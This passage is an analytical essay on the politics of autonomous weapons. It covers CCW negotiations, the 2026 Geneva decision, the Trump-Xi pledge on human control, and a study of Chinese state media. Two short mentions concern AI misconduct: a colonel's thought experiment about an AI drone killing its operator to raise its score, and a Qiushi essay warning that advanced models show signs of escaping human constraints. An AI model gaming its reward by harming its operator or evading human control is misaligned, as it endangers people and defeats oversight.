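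In a CCW working paper of July 2022, China kept the five characteristics but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It added a class of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war. Four years after its 2018 paper, China still defined the weapons to be prohibited as machines that nobody can stop, while a learning drone with an abort switch could count as acceptable. This supports the suspicion that China wanted a ban that would not require it to give anything up much better than the 2018 paper does on its own. However, the new class at least comes with conditions that a treaty could make stricter.

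The directive that the Pentagon reissued in January 2023 fits the article less well. It kept the earlier definition almost word for word, as well as the requirement of appropriate human judgment and the review by senior officials. The broad category that Bächle and Bareis criticise therefore remains, but the falling standard they described does not appear in the policy itself.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

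Bächle and Bareis expected little from the CCW, which decides by consensus. They cited an estimate that it was very unlikely to agree unanimously on a framework. Its talks had produced eleven voluntary principles in 2019, and in 2023 the member states told a group of experts to work out elements of an "instrument" without deciding what kind.

The group then made more progress than the article would suggest. From 2024 its Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that held this view (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The 2025 version characterises the weapons by what they do, in terms fairly close to the Pentagon's. A large group of states has therefore accepted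 the functional approach as a basis for negotiations, despite the ambiguities that Bächle and Bareis found in it.

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks, the CCW's 128 member states agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years but left open whether it will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar figure. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained that the military powers had created many obstacles, but added that a protocol "remains a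 possibility".

Negotiators spent hours that night on a handful of words. The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries refused to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed to "elaborate" one. The link between wording and intent is much clearer here than in the 2022 article, because the same delegates rejected one word and accepted a weaker one. The episode supports the claim that states use vague language to keep their options open.

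The reported dispute gives less support to the claim that unclear definitions prevent regulation, because it was about whether states would be bound. Under a consensus rule, a government can block a treaty even if it agrees with the others on what an autonomous weapon is. Definitions may become the main obstacle again, since Thoni expects a decision in the next two years on which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can merely regulate. China's two classes from 2022 would then matter a great deal. The news reports do not name China among the opponents of binding rules, which is compatible with a sincere wish for a treaty and also with the hope for one that would restrict China little.

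### Trump and Xi on human control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same week. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

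Bessent's sentence, quoted by Faisal in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), contains two different standards. It begins with humans being involved in "any" military decision and ends with a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". The first standard might require a sailor to approve each burst from Phalanx. Under the second, the gun could still fire by itself, and so perhaps could a drone that attacks one tank at a time. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

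Bächle and Bareis would expect this kind of language from both governments, although a minister speaking without a script on television may simply have been imprecise. A written text could remove the doubt by stating which actions count as major and what a person has to do to be "involved". An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list would probably satisfy the current wording.

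## The edited book on autonomous weapons and the study of Chinese state media

Film-makers, engineers, campaigners and newspapers, as well as governments, shape the picture of autonomous weapons. These non-government groups are the subject of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, which Bareis and Bächle edited for Bristol University Press in 2025. The book contains their introduction, twelve chapters and three works of art. The contributors include a political theorist, a scholar of Japanese and a retired US Air Force colonel.

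Most writers on these weapons ask first-order questions, such as whether a machine may ever decide to kill someone. Bareis and Bächle propose a second-order approach, which examines how the debate about such questions affects how people understand the weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, argued in 2009 that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers. A first-order critic would check whether the software can distinguish combatants from civilians, while Bareis and Bächle ask how people came to present an instrument of killing as ethical, and what they then imagine the machine to be. They argue that ethical debates help create the thing being debated, for instance a robot that seems able to judge right and wrong.

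Bächle had tried out the idea earlier with the media scholar Christoph Ernst. In *Autonomous weapons* (2019), they observed that experts reject comparisons with the Terminator films but still spend much of their time on speculative scenarios. The approach is good at finding assumptions that both sides of a debate share, but it can't show which side is right, since Arkin's claim could suit the arms industry and still be true.

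### Secrecy, awe, publicity and borderless violence

The introduction contains six reflections. The first four deal with how these weapons appear in public, and the last two with "autonomy effects" and the human as a formality.

Bareis and Bächle argue that because armies classify their newest weapons, outsiders respond with rumour and awe, as they did with the Manhattan Project. One of their examples is DARPA, the US research agency founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They say that such agencies often give up public accountability for speed. Private companies add to the problem. Elon Musk, who was unelected, could decide whether Ukraine's forces could use the Starlink satellite network.

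The fascination and the horror are much older than computers. Bareis and Bächle trace them to two familiar stories about technology. In one, people master nature with dams and railways. In the other, they extend the soldier's body with bows that kill at a distance or with Pervitin, the methamphetamine soldiers took in the Second World War. Both stories have a frightening version in which people lose control, which campaigners draw on when they speak of "killer robots".

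The third reflection is about strategic communication. Governments talk up their AI to deter enemies and assert their standing in the world. The names of the systems help, though the public can't learn from them how often the systems are wrong. American sailors call the Phalanx gun R2-D2, after the Star Wars robot. A Ukrainian developer described the software GIS Arta as "Uber for artillery", and Israel named a system that recommends targets Habsora, "the gospel".

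This seems to contradict the point about secrecy, since a weapon can't deter rivals who haven't heard of it. Both can be true if a government advertises that a weapon exists but hides how well it works. Rivals then have to guess, and cautious ones will assume it works well. Bareis and Bächle don't say this explicitly, but it is probably the best reason to read the two reflections together.

They use "fluidity of violence" to mean that force no longer stops at borders or waits for a declaration of war. After 2001 the United States claimed the right to attack terrorist groups wherever they were. Software makes this easier, because people can copy it and because similar code can recommend films or military targets. Jeremy Packer and Joshua Reeves add in their chapter that a system for finding enemies will always find more of them. The reflection on fluidity is the loosest of the four. Many of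 its examples are mercenaries, remotely piloted drones and ordinary air strikes, which would cross borders just as easily without any autonomy.

### Whether fully autonomous weapons exist

According to Bareis and Bächle, fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control are largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". Whether that is true depends almost entirely on the definition of autonomy. They also quote the Pentagon's functional definition, under which Phalanx has been an autonomous weapon since the 1980s.

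Ernst and Bächle defined autonomy more strictly. They classed Phalanx and its German counterpart Mantis as highly automated because both carry out predefined processes from a fixed position. Under their definition, an autonomous system has to move around and adapt to changing surroundings for some time. On that basis, they described the technology in 2019 as "not yet" realised.

Weapons have since come closer to meeting the functional definition. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were flying small attack drones whose software can steer the last stretch to the target if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones fall just short of the definition because a pilot still selects the target. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, meets it. The Harpy circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source without further approval. The introduction describes a similar mix in Ukraine,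 where hand grenades strapped to civilian drones, Soviet equipment and AI analysis are all in use at once.

So the claim holds only because "completely beyond human control" is such a strict criterion. China's 2018 definition was about as strict, and Ernst and Bächle suspected China of using it to distract from weapons that already existed. The 2025 wording could easily have the same effect, since readers may conclude that there is nothing to regulate yet. The editors plainly don't believe that, because they complain that the Geneva talks are far from regulating "the actual reality" of these weapons.

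### The comparison with firearms

Bareis and Bächle also argue that people worry about the wrong weapons. They write that conventional firearms do more harm than AI-assisted military technology, citing 48,830 deaths from "gun-related violence" in the United States in 2021, 22,309 in Mexico in 2022 and 8,388 in South Africa in 2021.

Suicides made up more than half of the American figure, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. gun death rates varied widely by state in 2021* (2023) and Newsy's *Report shows US gun deaths reached record levels during COVID pandemic*. That leaves fewer than 24,415 deaths of other kinds. Gramlich (2026) reports in *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* that the total has since fallen, to around 44,000 in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Gun suicides in the U.S. have increased, but gun homicides have fallen* indicates that the decline came from a drop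 in homicides, so the total is becoming a worse measure of violence against others.

Even half the figure is far more than the number of deaths anyone has traced to a weapon acting by itself. But the comparison ignores that civilians own most American guns and mostly use them in peacetime, while the debate about autonomous weapons is about war. It is also unclear how to count the deaths when software recommends a target and an ordinary bomb kills the people there, as reportedly happened in Gaza. If they count as AI-assisted, the gap is smaller than Bareis and Bächle suggest.

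Their economic comparison is even weaker. They compare $80.73 billion of "total economic activity" from the American firearms industry with a world market for military AI of $7.4 billion. The first number comes from the industry's trade association and measures something broader than sales.

They add that the use and trade of guns is beyond any "meaningful human control". This is clever but muddled. Control is lacking over who gets guns, but a pistol fires when a person pulls the trigger, which is the kind of control that campaigners want for autonomous weapons.

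Past harm is also a poor guide to what states should regulate. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and few people now think they should have waited for casualties. Bareis and Bächle are more convincing on the more modest point that cheap, familiar weapons also deserve the attention that futuristic ones attract.

### A survey in India

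The chapters use very different kinds of evidence. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan surveyed 510 adults in India through the polling company YouGov in January 2023. They wanted to know whether English-language stories about AI in war had reached India, whether Indians had stories of their own, and whether either kind affected their views on regulation. The questionnaire had ten questions, half of them open-ended, and took three to four minutes.

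Bode and Mohan described four stories. In "dominance", AI provides smarter weapons, and in "uprising", it overthrows its creators. "Gratification" is about machines as companions or guardians, and "alienation" is about what it still means to be human. Dominance was the best known, and 395 of the 510 respondents said they were familiar with it. It also influenced people's thinking most often (35%), followed by uprising (25%), alienation (19%) and gratification (16%).

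When asked what these stories overlooked, many respondents named Indian films. In *Robot* (2010), a scientist builds an android for the Indian army, and a rival makes it murderous by installing a red chip. A few respondents mentioned the ancient epic Mahabharata. Bode and Mohan assume that these respondents had its weapons in mind, such as a discus that finds its target and returns to its owner, the god Krishna. The discus is autonomous only in the sense that it extends Krishna's will.

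Bode and Mohan report that 52% thought the four stories overlooked something important. But this figure counts everyone who gave a substantive answer along with those who simply said yes, and one of the substantive answers they quote is "They are making UAV". The chart they print with this question doesn't match these results and appears to belong to a later question.

In the survey, 57% said that popular culture had influenced their views on regulation. When asked how, half of all respondents said they didn't know, and another 15% gave invalid answers, some apparently written by AI. Bode and Mohan sensibly decline to draw a firm conclusion. People are bad at knowing what has influenced them, so a better test would show a film clip to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone about regulation. The sample also leaves out Indians who don't read English or don't fill in online surveys,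 which is a large omission in a study of Indian folklore.

### A simulator for ethical targeting

Jens Hälterlein studied documents from the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a new fighter aircraft that will fly with drones and share data through a "combat cloud". In 2019 Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a working group on the responsible use of this technology. Its lead scientist, Wolfgang Koch, argues that more automation can mean more human control, because AI gives the operator a clearer view of the battlefield. Koch calls the goal "accountable responsibility", meaning that a particular person must always answer for a decision.

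To try this out, the project built an Ethical AI Demonstrator, which simulates the search for enemy air defences. Hälterlein analyses a screenshot of it from a 2021 presentation. The software has found two vehicles in an aerial image and labelled one of them a Russian Pantsir air-defence system, with a probability of 83%. It marks the cannon and radar in red to show what the label is based on, and the operator can click to review or investigate.

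Hälterlein first objects that an operator who checks every object loses the speed that justified the software, while one who doesn't has to trust it. More fundamentally, he questions whether checking would help the operator understand the result. The red squares don't show how the software recognised a radar, or why the radar belongs to a Pantsir rather than another vehicle. In a busy street the software would also have to hide the less likely targets, so someone would have to choose a cut-off, and operators tend to overlook whatever the screen doesn't highlight.

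The numbers on the screen support him. The second vehicle has a score of 79%. If both scores are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that both labels are right is 0.83 × 0.79, or about 66%. The software would then mislabel at least one vehicle about a third of the time, even in a scene with only two vehicles.

Hälterlein concludes that responsible use is an impossible task for the operator. A screenshot and a set of position papers aren't enough to support that conclusion, because he didn't observe anyone using the system. Speed also matters less for some targets than for others. An operator can spend several minutes on a parked air-defence vehicle if no aircraft is about to fly past it. But his analysis does show that "explainable" AI can give operators reasons without any way to check them, which is a serious problem for Koch's idea of control.

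### Military AI in Chinese state media

Bächle's own chapter, written with Xiran Liu, then a master's student in Zurich, makes up for a weakness of the 2022 article by using material in the original Chinese. Bächle and Liu collected around 50 articles that state media published between 2017 and 2024. Their main source was People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, which also republishes articles from the army's press. They searched for "military AI", "autonomous weapon" and "unmanned system" in Chinese and read the results for common themes.

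There was little material to study. Searches for terms like "military AI" and "autonomous weapons" returned fewer than 20 articles a year. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with over 220 million users, a question about AI in the military had 18 answers.

The first of their four themes is caution, which is the prevailing tone. In September 2024, for instance, Pei and colleagues warned in the army's newspaper that weapons which choose their own targets hand life-and-death decisions to machines. State media also covered at length a conference in Vienna that April, where Austria's foreign minister compared the rise of such weapons to the "Oppenheimer moment".

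The caution has grown over the years. In early November 2018 a writer in the army's newspaper called military AI a "double-edged sword" but acknowledged that it could protect national security. Three weeks later, after Xi Jinping had urged scientists to take the lead in AI, another writer in the same paper complained that "excessive worry" could hold the technology back. By 2023 such optimism had almost disappeared. One article from that year opens with a story, told by an American colonel at a British conference, about an AI drone that killed its operator to get a higher score. The colonel soon explained that it was a thought experiment. Bächle and Liu repeat the story without this correction, which would have made it a better illustration of the mixture of fact and fiction their book discusses than most of their examples.

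Bächle and Liu's third theme is that caution lets China appear as a responsible power. They cite a Chinese news agency that, in its report on a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, stressed China's wish to work with other countries. China then declined to endorse the summit's "blueprint for action", which about 60 countries supported. They don't mention this, although it is stronger evidence for their argument than the report.

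Chinese outlets mostly treat military AI as something other countries do. By a rough count, at least a third of the relevant articles on People's Daily Online in 2023 and 2024 dealt with the American military, often very critically. The most explicit references to China's own military AI were about flight training. One article welcomed the new defence AI centre in South Africa, a country friendly to China, and left out the risks.

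A third of fewer than 40 articles is only about a dozen. The American armed forces also publish a great deal about their AI, so newspapers in Germany or Brazil might well give them a third of the coverage too. Bächle and Liu would need to compare coverage across countries to show that the share reflects a Chinese strategy.

### Two meanings of zizhu

The chapter's most useful finding concerns the word *zizhu* (自主), which can mean "autonomous" but also "independent" or "self-reliant". Bächle and Liu point out that 自主研发武器 means developing weapons independently, without foreign help, while the same words in a different order, 研发自主武器, mean developing autonomous weapons. Chinese state media consistently use the first phrase.

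An analyst who relies on keywords or a poor translation could therefore mistake a boast about a Chinese-made missile for an announcement of an autonomous weapon. Coverage of the 2019 National Day parade contains many such boasts. It also describes the drones as "unmanned" and never mentions artificial intelligence, which Bächle and Liu take as a sign that state media avoid applying the term to Chinese weapons.

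The choice of search terms weakens that inference. Chinese military writers have their own word for AI-enabled war, usually translated as "intelligentized" warfare, and it was not among the three terms. An article that praised an "intelligentized" brigade without using any of the three would not have entered the sample. Bächle and Liu themselves report that even the parade coverage described "unmanned and intelligent" systems as the future of war. State media may write more openly about Chinese military AI than the chapter suggests, but use a different word for it. A second search with the missing term would settle this fairly quickly.

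### Responsibility and deterrence

Bächle and Liu conclude that China makes a show of responsibility in international debates while it uses AI to intimidate and deter. The 50 articles they studied support the claim about responsibility much better than the claim about deterrence. They base the latter mainly on material from outside the sample, such as a rifle-carrying robot dog shown in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, and on doctrines like the Three Warfares. They admit that secrecy may explain part of the silence about Chinese weapons. If silence counts as a show of responsibility and display counts as deterrence, almost any coverage would fit their conclusion.

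They also record an objection that could undermine it. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that China's AI policy is not a concerted national strategy directed from the top. In his account, local governments, companies and other domestic groups compete for money, and many have little awareness of geopolitics. If he is right, a cautious newspaper and an ambitious weapons laboratory may just belong to different organisations with different aims, rather than being parts of one plan.

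Bächle and Liu reply that international tension makes central direction more likely. A better reply is that Zeng writes about AI policy, whereas Bächle and Liu's evidence comes from the press, which the Party's propaganda department supervises closely. The army newspaper's change of tone after Xi's remarks in 2018 looks centrally directed. Still, Zeng's point counts against treating the press and the arms programme as two sides of a single actor.

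China later showed drones for use in the air, on land and at sea at a large military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. This fits the claim about displaying power, and it suggests that the reticence Bächle and Liu found in newspaper articles did not extend to displays of hardware. To find out whether state media now discuss military AI openly, someone would have to count how often the coverage uses "intelligent" as well as "unmanned".

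Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, later published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay continues the trend towards caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that this caution is a performance. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, and a government that only wanted to impress foreign diplomats would have little reason to alarm them. Real worry among the leadership is at least as good an explanation. However, the warning is about AI models in general, so a government could sincerely believe it and still continue building armed drones.
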